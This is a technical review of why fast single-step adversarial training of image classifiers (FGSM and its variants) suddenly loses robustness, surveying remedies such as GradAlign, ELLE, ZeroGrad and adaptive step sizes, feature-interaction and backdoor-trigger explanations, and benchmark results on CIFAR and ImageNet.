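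Single runs on ImageNet are weak evidence, and results differ too much between set-ups to show whether a random start helps there. At a radius of 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM-RS kept 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the opposite at the same radius, with FGSM-RS collapsing and plain FGSM staying robust.

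### Can a network be robust without linearity?

A robust network does not need a linear loss, because small gradients can make up for inconsistent ones. Suppose the loss ripples between 0.09 and 0.11 within the perturbation radius. The gradient can point in a completely different direction at every point, so gradient alignment may be close to zero. But even a loss of 0.11 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct class, so no perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer.

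Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. They trained a five-layer convolutional network with FGSM at ε = 16/255, and its robustness recovered even though local linearity was close to zero. They relate this to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again.

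They also used a penalty that pushes the network's weight matrices towards orthogonality. The usual form of such a penalty is

$$\|WW^{\top}-I\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − I, where W is a layer's weight matrix and I the identity matrix. It is zero when the rows of W have length one and are at right angles to each other. Such a layer never increases the distance between two inputs, and neither does a ReLU. A network made of these layers cannot amplify a perturbation, which limits the size of its gradients. However, the ReLUs can still switch on and off as the image moves, so the gradient's direction can still change. The penalty thus restricts sensitivity without directly requiring linearity, which makes it a useful contrast to GradAlign.

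The limit on amplification is too loose to explain robustness by itself. On an image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, an FGSM perturbation at 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 3.5. With orthogonal weights, the class scores could still change by that much in total, which is often enough to change the predicted class.

Sivashankar and Selvam's result is a limited counterexample to the claim that linearity is strictly necessary. It comes from a small network at a single radius, and that network collapsed before it recovered. Near-zero linearity can also obstruct PGD, so high accuracy under PGD is weaker evidence of robustness in such a network than in one with a smooth loss. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues saw a ResNet-18 recover, the distortion of its loss surface disappeared while the network was robust.

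Abad Rocamora and colleagues' training curves suggest, less strongly, that linearity is not necessary to avoid collapse. During the first 15 epochs, the plain FGSM network did not collapse, even though its linearity error was about ten times that of the ELLE network. That finding led them to develop ELLE-A. A network can evidently tolerate considerable nonlinearity, but no one has yet measured a general threshold at which it becomes dangerous.

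### From remedy to cause

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) claims that the collapse is "intrinsically caused by the model's local non-linearity". It argues that the known remedies all reduce this nonlinearity or its effect: regularizers flatten the loss surface, and better starting points for the attack produce better adversarial examples.

A better starting point for the perturbation can delay catastrophic overfitting, but it does not remove the cause. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* describes an experiment that used seven-step PGD to find the starting point for each single-step perturbation. This should give a much better start than random noise, but training still collapsed when the radius was large enough or when it ran for long enough. The paper also reports that multi-step training itself can collapse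 with some combinations of step size and number of steps.

The regularizers are better evidence, especially GradAlign, which leaves the attack unchanged and adds only one term to the loss. Its success shows that preserving linearity prevents the collapse. We would expect this if nonlinearity were the origin of the problem, but also if something else, such as growing weights or the structure of the data, first made the loss nonlinear and the nonlinearity then disabled the attack.

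A penalty can also prevent the collapse through its side effects. For example, GradAlign may suppress noise-sensitive filters like the one that dominated the four-filter network, which could stabilize training in ways beyond keeping FGSM accurate. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to change the suspected origin of the nonlinearity while leaving the attack and the loss function unchanged.

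### The remedies under one protocol

Comparing published results is difficult because each group uses its own schedules and settings. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and data augmentation, using three random seeds. These are its AutoAttack accuracies, with standard deviations, for the methods most relevant here:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
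|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 2,943 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 2,937 |
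| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7,027 |

NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on an image and on a noisy copy. This pushes the outputs towards being locally constant, which is a special case of linearity. LIET removes label information during training and has no explicit linearity penalty.

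The benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, so a collapse may show up only as a lower score or a larger spread between seeds. A small spread does not prove stability. Plain FGSM collapsed in all of Pan's repeats, yet its spread on CIFAR-10 is only 0.30 points. GradAlign and N-FGSM score too high to have collapsed early, but they could have collapsed after their best checkpoints were saved.

Pan and Yao interpret the large spreads of ELLE and FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 as signs of catastrophic overfitting. ELLE's AutoAttack results fit two runs with about 47% accuracy and one with about 3%. But its PGD-10 accuracy averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so all three runs must have scored at least about 46%. The failed network thus resisted PGD-10 despite having almost no robustness, and selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy could not reveal the problem.

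This failure contrasts with Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, in which ELLE was stable at both radii. The penalty may have been too weak for the benchmark's longer schedule. The loss may also have become nonlinear mainly along the attack directions, where a penalty based on random points barely detects it. Measuring curvature in the failed run could distinguish these explanations. Either way, training with a linearity penalty does not guarantee that the trained network's loss is linear.

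The explicit linearity penalties, GradAlign and ELLE, also do not give the best results. LIET beats both on all three datasets. NuAT beats both on CIFAR-10 but does much worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Kim and colleagues' method, which trains on intermediate step lengths, reaches 52.40% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack.

GradAlign's training time becomes a serious drawback on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are larger. It took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD with weight averaging, and the resulting network was nearly two points less robust under AutoAttack.

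## Data features that push the network towards a curved loss surface

FGSM fails when the loss curves within the perturbation radius. To find out why FGSM training makes the loss curve, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed the training images but kept the attack and the loss function the same. They found that adding a faint pattern to the images can cause catastrophic overfitting at radii where it does not normally occur.

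### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any property of an image that helps to predict its class. It is robust if it still predicts the class after the worst perturbation allowed within the radius ε, and non-robust if an attacker can erase or reverse it within that radius. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on ε. At ε = 8/255, the outline of a ship is probably robust, but a texture whose brightness varies by only 3/255 is not, however well it predicts the class on clean images, because an attacker can overwrite it.

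Ordinary training does not produce robust networks, which suggests that robust features are harder to learn. During a collapse, clean accuracy tends to rise as robustness disappears. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore asked whether the collapse is a return to easy, non-robust features. This is hard to test on CIFAR-10 photographs because nobody can list their robust and non-robust features, so the researchers added features whose robustness they could control.

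### A faint pattern for each class

They gave each class y a fixed pattern v(y), in which every pixel value is +1 or −1, and added it with strength β to every image x of that class:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

The patterns look like broad light and dark blocks because they came from the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves from coarse to fine. β is the change in each pixel, so we can compare it directly with ε. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, with plain FGSM for 30 epochs and tested it with 50-step PGD.

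FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 does not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 6/255. With the patterns added, the result at these radii depended on β:

- When β was well below ε, robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was well above ε, robust accuracy was high.

At ε = 8/255, where FGSM training already collapses on the original images, it also collapsed for most values of β.

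A short calculation shows why values of β near ε are special. Take a classifier that uses only the patterns and scores each class k by the inner product of the image with v(k). Suppose that the patterns of the correct class y and another class k are orthogonal, so they differ in exactly half of the d pixel values. After the worst perturbation, the score of y exceeds that of k by

$$\langle x,\,v(y)-v(k)\rangle+(\beta-\varepsilon)\,d.$$

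If β is far above ε, the second term is large and the patterns alone give a robust answer. If β is far below ε, an attacker can replace one class's pattern with another's, so the patterns are useless under attack. In between, the second term is small and the first term, the accidental overlap between the photograph and the patterns, can decide the outcome.

For example, the second term is 2/255 per pixel when β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. If v(k) is light on the left and dark on the right, and the photograph has no overlap with v(y), the classifier fails when the photograph's left half is on average more than 4/255 brighter than its right half. Without an attack, the second term would be four times as large. A pattern of this strength is therefore a very good feature on clean images but is not enough for robust classification. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove a similar condition for two classes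 and perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

The effect also appeared in a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100 (where the collapsed network also resisted PGD through gradient masking). Random patterns of +1 and −1 also caused the collapse, so low frequencies are not essential. The critical strength sometimes differed from ε. It was slightly lower on CIFAR-100, and it was 7/255 to 8/255 on Tiny ImageNet, where ε was 6/255.

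### Which features the network uses

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features a network relied on by measuring its accuracy on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test images: with the correct patterns, with no patterns, and with shuffled patterns that belong to the wrong classes. Accuracy should be the same on all three if the network relies only on the photographs. If it relies only on the patterns, accuracy should be very high with the correct patterns, no better than chance without patterns, and close to 0% with shuffled ones.

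With β = 8/255, ordinary training produced a network that relied only on the patterns. PGD training at ε = 6/255 produced a network that used both the patterns and the original image content. It was more accurate with the correct patterns, but could still classify many images with no patterns or shuffled ones. FGSM training at first gave similar results to PGD training. After the collapse, around epoch 8, accuracy fell on images with no patterns and on images with shuffled patterns, and the network behaved like the one from ordinary training.

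Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how much information about the photographs remained inside the network by training simple classifiers to recognize the original images from the output of its second-to-last layer. The accuracy of these classifiers kept rising during PGD training, while during FGSM training it rose at a similar rate until the collapse and then declined. The FGSM network was therefore learning from the photographs before the collapse and lost this information only afterwards.

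### Curvature with and without overlap

To measure curvature, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues averaged the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over 100 training images. This average rose steeply in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD. Around epoch 8 it levelled off under PGD but jumped under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. PGD can find the high-loss points that curvature creates inside the perturbation radius, which plain FGSM training never reaches.

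They conjectured that curvature rises because a robust network must combine the patterns with information from the photographs, which requires more nonlinear features. To test this, they removed each photograph's component along the patterns before adding the pattern for its class, which eliminates the first term in the formula above. The patterns are then robust on their own if β is above ε and useless under attack if it is below, so the network never needs to combine them with information from the photographs. No combination of β and ε they tested led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both attacks.

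This control is good evidence that the overlap matters, because it kept the attack, network and pattern strength the same. But removing the overlap also makes the task easier, since one linear feature can solve it robustly when β exceeds ε. The result is therefore also consistent with any explanation in which harder tasks produce more curvature.

With the overlap left in place, curvature also depended on β. At ε = 6/255, it rose and then stabilized for β = 2/255, when the network relied mainly on the photographs. It rose much less for β = 20/255, when the patterns were robust by themselves. Curvature later exploded only for β = 8/255.

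The early rise is harder to interpret because the eigenvalue depends on the scale of the loss. During training, gradients and second derivatives can grow together without making FGSM's linear approximation worse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 run on plain CIFAR-10, gradient alignment, which does not depend on scale, was higher just before the collapse than at the start of training. Scale alone is less likely to explain the hundredfold gap after the collapse.

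The eigenvalue also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of each image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimated it from gradients at points 0.1 away from the image on either side, so the estimate includes ReLU kinks within that distance. An FGSM perturbation at 6/255 is much longer, about 1.3 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

### Removing fine detail from natural images

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also changed the natural features of CIFAR-10 without adding any patterns. They applied a low-pass filter, which removes the finest waves from each image, and trained on the result:

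| Radius and training images | Robust accuracy, FGSM training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, FGSM training | Clean accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 0.0% | 50.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| 8/255, low-pass | 47.0% | 49.7% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 16/255, original | 0.0% | 29.2% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| 16/255, low-pass | 0.0% | 28.4% | 78.6% | 66.9% |

Removing a few of the highest frequencies prevented the collapse at 8/255, but no amount of filtering helped at 16/255. Julia Grabinski and colleagues had earlier attributed the collapse to aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network shrinks its internal images without first smoothing them. Their remedy, a low-pass filter inside the network, also failed at 16/255.

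Fine image detail therefore contributes to the collapse at 8/255, but it cannot be the general cause. The main experiment also supports this conclusion, because its injected patterns were low-frequency. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that some features of the filtered images are robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255, so they could play the same role at 16/255 as the injected patterns. This is consistent with the definition of a robust feature, but they did not identify any such features.

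Training at 8/255 may also have succeeded because filtered images make it less likely to enlarge noise-sensitive filters, such as the edge detector that dominated Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network. Such a filter responds mainly to fine detail, so it would detect little in a filtered photograph.

### From injected patterns to natural features

The explanation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose has four steps:

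1. To become robust, the network combines easy non-robust features with harder robust ones.
2. Combining them makes the loss more curved.
3. The curvature makes FGSM ineffective.
4. Without an effective attack, training continues much as it would on clean images, and the network goes back to relying on the easy features.

They call the collapse a "learning shortcut", but the four steps don't require training to select for curvature as a way to escape the attack.

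Pan found changes on plain CIFAR-10 that fit the last step. Over 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. But the collapse did not clearly reduce the training loss. When Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the end.

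The 7.5% figure may understate the change because Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, even a perfect ten-class network has a loss of about 1.44, so the same change in loss is a smaller percentage than it would be without smoothing. However, smoothing does not explain why the collapsed weights had no lower loss than the average.

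The evidence that this explanation extends from injected patterns to natural features is limited. On plain CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that curvature rose together under FGSM and PGD, then jumped under FGSM at the collapse, as it did with the patterns. But that jump should appear whenever nonlinearity disables FGSM, whatever caused the nonlinearity. The same objection applies to their finding that GradAlign and N-FGSM prevent the collapse on the modified images, although both need stronger settings as β grows. The low-pass experiment is better evidence because it changes natural features directly, but it worked at only one of the two radii.

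They also prove that robust classification can require a more complicated function than ordinary classification. In the dataset they construct, one input value separates two classes, but some inputs lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can push them across. For these inputs, the label also depends on whether the sum of k hidden bits is odd or even. A linear classifier can be accurate on this dataset but not robust. Their robust classifier uses both kinds of information and is a polynomial of degree k.

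This supports the first step but not the second, because a function can be highly nonlinear overall and still be flat near the images. The robust classifier rounds the bits, so its output is constant within the radius around every data point.

The injected patterns also differ from natural features in that they are identical for every image of a class and predict the class perfectly. The experiments show that interaction between features can cause a collapse. Such interaction plausibly causes collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 too, but nobody has identified the natural features that would have to interact.

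A collapsed network also differs from an ordinary non-robust one. FGSM usually fools the ordinary network but not the collapsed one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) calls the two "fundamentally different" and reports that a one-step attack with a random start can still find harmful directions when the collapse occurs. The two networks can rely on similar features and still have differently shaped loss surfaces.

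*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) finds a similarity between the two in their kernels, which record how much a weight update on one image changes the network's output on another. It concludes that a collapsed network depends only on some non-robust features, but says the root cause is unclear. It then assumes that the one-step attack itself puts shortcut features into the training images.

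### Perturbations that work like a backdoor trigger

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop the idea that the shortcut lies in the perturbation. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained network then predicts that label whenever the trigger appears. "Unlearnable" datasets use a related method to prevent unauthorized training. Their publishers perturb every image but keep the correct labels, so a network learns the perturbations and does poorly on clean images. The patterns of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues have much the same effect under ordinary training.

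On this account, the collapse is a weak version of training on unlearnable data, with FGSM perturbations as the triggers. The most direct evidence that these perturbations carry information about the labels used to create them comes from an earlier paper on "self-fitting". *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* assigned each training image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label. The network's predictions would match the random labels 10% of the time by chance, and a working attack should make matches rarer. After the collapse, the predictions matched more than 90% of the time at ε = 16/255 and up to about 40% at 8/255.

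In a collapsed network trained at 8/255, removing the first-layer channel with the most variable output cut FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% and left clean accuracy at about 76%. Removing such a channel from a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. After pruning, further training restored the collapsed network's robustness for some epochs before it collapsed again. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that channels carrying information about the image can also vary strongly, so high variance alone doesn't identify a trigger detector.

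Zhao and colleagues go further and propose that each class has its own universal trigger. They added a term to the FGSM-RS training loss that pushes each image's perturbation away from the average for its class. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, final accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 0.00% to 33.99%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 14.76%. Why this works is unclear, because the term is built on gradient signs and can guide training only if the implementation replaces them with something smoother.

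Other results from the same work fit poorly with a strong universal trigger. After the collapse, perturbations from different classes became indistinguishable by the distance measure that Zhao and colleagues used. They argue that the triggers are only a small part of the perturbations, and leave extracting them to future work. The random-label result could occur without universal triggers, because a perturbation could encode its label differently in each image.

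Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. They trained collapsed FGSM-RS networks on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM-RS training. When they fine-tuned all the weights, all three runs stayed stable and ended with 34.35% accuracy under PGD-10, although they report that the collapse tends to recur. If FGSM images were no different from clean images after the collapse, an epoch of clean training should change little. The perturbed images therefore seem to help keep the network collapsed.

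Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and that penalizing these weights prevents the collapse. This fits the landscape explanation equally well, since large weights can amplify small perturbations and make the loss more nonlinear.

The backdoor account is compatible with the landscape explanation, because a trigger that works only at nearly full strength also bends the loss surface. The self-fitting paper plots the network's probability for the label used in the attack against the step size. The probability falls at first, then rises again near the full step, so the loss peaks inside the radius.

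The self-fitting paper attributes the loss of gradient alignment to the network's reliance on its own perturbations, but it is less clear which comes first. In the paper's experiments, the match with random labels increased gradually after the collapse, and at 8/255 it stayed far from complete even though PGD accuracy had fallen to almost zero. This suggests that the network learns to read labels from the perturbations mostly after FGSM has failed. The backdoor account therefore better explains why the collapsed state persists than what starts it.

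These results also qualify the claim by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that FGSM perturbations point in "meaningless directions" after the collapse. Their paper showed that the perturbations no longer align with the injected patterns and shift towards high frequencies, but the perturbations could still contain information about the label in a form unrelated to those patterns.

### Features shared between classes

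*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that collapsed networks lose features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Its measure starts from the fact that the score for a class is a weighted sum of the outputs of the second-to-last layer. For each class i, the vector Aᵢ lists the average contribution of each output to that class's score on perturbed images of the class. The measure then adds up the positive cosines between the vectors of different classes:

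$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(\cos(A_i,A_j),\,0\big)$$

During PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CAS was 25.6 when the network was most robust, an average of about 0.28 over the 90 ordered pairs of different classes. It fell to 9.0 by the end of training as robust overfitting set in. After a collapse in fast adversarial training, it was 2.1, or about 0.02 per pair.

The explanation for robust overfitting is that features shared between classes also raise the scores of wrong classes, so once the training loss is low, training can reduce it further by discarding them. This explanation doesn't fit the timing of catastrophic overfitting well. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 run, the network still misclassified more than half of the FGSM test images just before it collapsed, so its loss under attack was not yet low.

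The loss of shared features is more likely to be a consequence of the collapse than a cause, and so to follow from the change in the loss surface. Ordinarily trained networks also have a much lower CAS than adversarially trained ones. In the injected-pattern experiments, information about the photographs declined only after the collapse.

If losing shared features caused the collapse, methods that preserve them should help prevent it. The cross-class paper argues that label smoothing preserves them, and proves this for a simple linear model. But all of Pan's plain FGSM runs used label smoothing of 0.4 and still collapsed. Pan did not measure CAS, so we don't know whether the smoothing preserved the features in those runs.

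## Small gradients, concentrated gradients and weight updates that amplify nonlinearity

Data features may explain why a loss surface becomes curved, but not why a network that has trained stably for twenty epochs can lose its robustness within about 100 batches. For that to happen, small weight updates must cause a large change in the attack. FGSM is prone to this because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A pixel moves by the full ε even if its gradient is almost zero, so a small weight update that flips the gradient's sign changes the pixel's perturbation by 2ε.

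In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argued that these jumps play a key role in the collapse. They also suggested that the collapse comes late because a network's input gradients become sparser as it becomes robust, so more of their components lie close to zero.

### A sign flip in a two-pixel image

For an image with two pixels, a loss gradient of (0.50, 0.01) and ε = 8/255, FGSM moves both pixels up by 8/255. If an update changes the gradient's second component to −0.01, the gradient turns by about 2 degrees, but the perturbation turns by 90 degrees because the second pixel now moves down by 8/255.

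On a linear loss this hardly matters. FGSM gains 0.51ε before and after the flip, and even the outdated perturbation would still gain 0.49ε.

The flip matters much more if the loss is curved. Suppose the mixed second derivative for the two pixels, H₁₂, is 8 and the other second derivatives are zero. Before the flip, the FGSM perturbation raises the loss by 0.024. After the flip, FGSM's new perturbation raises it by only 0.008, although the old one would still raise it by 0.023. Small gradients therefore can't break FGSM by themselves. They make its choice of direction fragile, and curvature makes a wrong choice weaken the attack much more.

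A real image has many such pixels. If the 35% of pixels with the smallest gradients took new random signs, about half of those signs would flip, and the cosine similarity between the old and new FGSM perturbations would be 0.65.

### The derivative of the sign function

Golgooni and colleagues support their idea with a derivation, given here for a single image and a full FGSM step. Write gᵢ for the loss gradient at pixel i of the original image. The derivation needs the second derivatives of the loss taken once in a weight and once in a pixel, which form a matrix M:

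$$M_{ki}=\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_k\,\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta_k}$$

Its column Mᵢ lists how fast each weight changes the gradient at pixel i. The derivative of the sign function is twice the Dirac delta D, an idealized spike that is infinite at zero and zero everywhere else. Since the FGSM perturbation is δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\delta_i}{\partial\theta}=2\varepsilon\,D(g_i)\,M_i.$$

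At a smooth minimum of the training loss, the full derivative with respect to the weights is zero, so its fixed-perturbation part must cancel the part that comes from changes in the perturbation:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\delta\ \text{fixed}}=-\sum_i 2\varepsilon\,D(g_i)\,M_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta)$$

If some pixel's gradient is zero at the original image but not at the perturbed one, and its column Mᵢ is not zero, the right-hand side is infinite. The left-hand side is the gradient that training follows, so Golgooni and colleagues conclude that a network close to a local minimum may undergo a huge weight update.

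That conclusion doesn't hold for ordinary FGSM training, which treats the perturbation as a constant and so pushes the left-hand side towards zero without balancing it against the right. The left-hand side is also finite wherever the network has finite derivatives, so the equation has no solution at such a point if the right-hand side is infinite. The point is therefore not a smooth minimum, but this doesn't determine the size of the next update.

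A finite version of the argument survives. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the gradient at pixel i changes by about MᵢᵀΔθ. Its sign flips if this change opposes gᵢ and

$$|g_i|<|M_i^{\top}\Delta\theta|.$$

The next time training perturbs the image, each flipped pixel lands 2ε away from where it would otherwise have been. This happens even if the perturbation is a constant within each update, because FGSM recomputes it each time training returns to the image. This abrupt change in the training example changes the weight gradient by an amount that depends on M.

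### Weight jumps and two remedies

Golgooni and colleagues looked for such jumps in a PreActResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a step of 2ε. The weights of three convolutional kernels changed far more in the epoch of the collapse than in other epochs. The perturbations for a fixed batch of images also changed sharply from one epoch to the next.

At their batch size of 128, an epoch contains about 390 updates. A large difference between its first and last weights could come from one huge update or from many ordinary updates in similar directions, which is the kind of drift Pan believes causes the collapse. The jump in the perturbations is also weak evidence, because it would follow from any explanation in which gradients become erratic. The jump disappeared when Golgooni and colleagues trained without the smallest 35% of gradient components. But this also prevented the collapse,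 so the jump should have disappeared whether or not small gradients caused it.

They turned the idea into two training methods. ZeroGrad sets the smallest fraction q of each image's gradient components to zero before taking the signs, so those pixels keep their random starting values. MultiGrad computes gradients from several random starts, usually three, and moves only the pixels whose signs agree in all of them. It needs more gradients than FGSM, but they can be computed in parallel. MultiGrad checks for agreement because small gradients are not always fragile, and freezing a stable pixel weakens the attack without any benefit. The test is lenient, though, because with three starts a pixel whose signs were random would still pass a quarter of the time.

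When the loss is nearly linear, removing the small components of the gradient reduces the FGSM gain only slightly. If the components followed a bell curve around zero, the smallest 35% by magnitude would contribute about 10% of the gain, and less if the gradient were sparser.

The results below come from 30-epoch runs at ε = 8/255 with two random seeds. ZeroGrad used q = 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and q = 0.45 on CIFAR-100.

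| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-50 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrad | 81.61% | 47.55% | 53.70% | 25.08% |
| MultiGrad | 81.38% | 47.85% | 53.32% | 25.31% |
| FGSM-RS, step 1.25ε | 84.32% | 45.10% | 49.33% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS, step ε | not in the comparison | not in the comparison | 56.94% | 23.78% |
| GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 51.92% | 24.52% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 51.29% | 26.79% |

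Both methods match GradAlign without its double backpropagation. ZeroGrad also works with a step of 2ε, where FGSM-RS collapses. However, ZeroGrad needs tuning because the best q depends on the dataset, the network and ε.

These results have a serious confound as evidence for the small-gradient explanation, because freezing pixels also shortens the perturbation. With a step of 2ε, every moving pixel ends at −ε or ε, while the frozen ones stay at random values. On CIFAR-10, the average squared change per pixel is therefore 0.65ε² + 0.35ε²/3, or about 0.77ε². This perturbation has the same length as one that moves every pixel by 7.0/255. The corresponding figure for FGSM-RS with a step of 1.25ε is 7.1/255.

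The CIFAR-100 results also fit this reading. ZeroGrad's equivalent change there is about 6.7/255. FGSM-RS collapsed at 7.1/255 but not with the shorter step, equivalent to 6.5/255. N-FGSM showed that perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse, but it could explain ZeroGrad's success. Freezing a random 35% of the pixels would separate the two explanations, because the perturbations would be as long as ZeroGrad's but would still include the small gradients.

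### Images with large gradients collapse first

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* that images with large gradients are the most likely to cause catastrophic overfitting. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that small gradients cause it.

They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM-RS with ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, and the network did not collapse. They averaged the Euclidean norm of each training image's input gradient over the 30 epochs, then ranked the images by this average. Each tenth of the ranking contained about equal numbers of all ten classes. They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255, and it collapsed. The loss surface became distorted first around the top tenth of images, where the loss peaked in the middle of the allowed range. It was less distorted around the bottom tenth.

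Huang and colleagues also trained separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients, or with the largest. They kept the number of updates equal and measured PGD-10 accuracy on the whole training set. No network collapsed at a step size of 10/255. As they increased the step size, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

This does not directly contradict ZeroGrad, because the norm measures the overall size of an image's gradient, while ZeroGrad's threshold is relative to the other pixels in the same image. Multiplying a gradient by ten raises its norm tenfold, but ZeroGrad still freezes the same pixels. The gradient (10, 0.01) has a much larger norm than (0.5, 0.5), yet its second entry is much closer to changing sign.

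The two findings would conflict if weight updates changed every image's gradient by about the same absolute amount, because the signs of large gradients would then flip least often. It seems more likely that images to which the network is very sensitive also have gradients that change a lot with the weights, but neither group counted sign flips for each image. A simple test would be to count them in the tenth of images with the largest gradients and the tenth with the smallest.

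Huang and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that FGSM training on a sensitive image may lower the loss only near the edge of the radius and let it rise inside. If the curvature stays the same, however, a large gradient should protect FGSM, because the step size at which the attack leaves the loss unchanged, 2G/|κ|, grows with the gradient's ℓ1 norm G. Their result therefore requires images with large gradients to have disproportionately large negative curvature. This is plausible, but the sorting also separates easy images from hard ones. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident of the correct class, so a large average gradient often marks an image that the network finds difficult. The curvature could result from this difficulty rather than from the large gradient itself.

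Their remedy gives image i a step size that depends on a running average vᵢ of its squared gradient norm:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here γ and c are constants. Training already computes the gradient for the attack, so the rule adds negligible computation. With this rule, a WideResNet-28-10 did not collapse under FGSM-RS, even though its average step was 10.8/255, compared with 8/255 in the fixed-step version. As in Kim and colleagues' control experiment, the outcome evidently depends on which images get the long steps as well as on the average step length.

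The full method, ATAS, also starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch, because images with small steps could otherwise never reach the far side of the allowed range. Huang and colleagues report that ATAS avoided the collapse and improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their proof that it converges faster assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the input, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

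### Concentrated gradients and the choice of norm

The jump of 2ε comes from the ℓ∞ constraint, which limits each pixel separately and so lets an attack move unimportant pixels as far as important ones. An ℓ2 constraint limits the perturbation's total Euclidean length, and the attack moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observe that the collapse is more common in ℓ∞ training. Their WideResNet-28-10 collapsed on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training at 8/255 but remained stable with ℓ2 training at 32/255. The gradient norm rose when the ℓ∞ run collapsed, with no such rise in the ℓ2 run.

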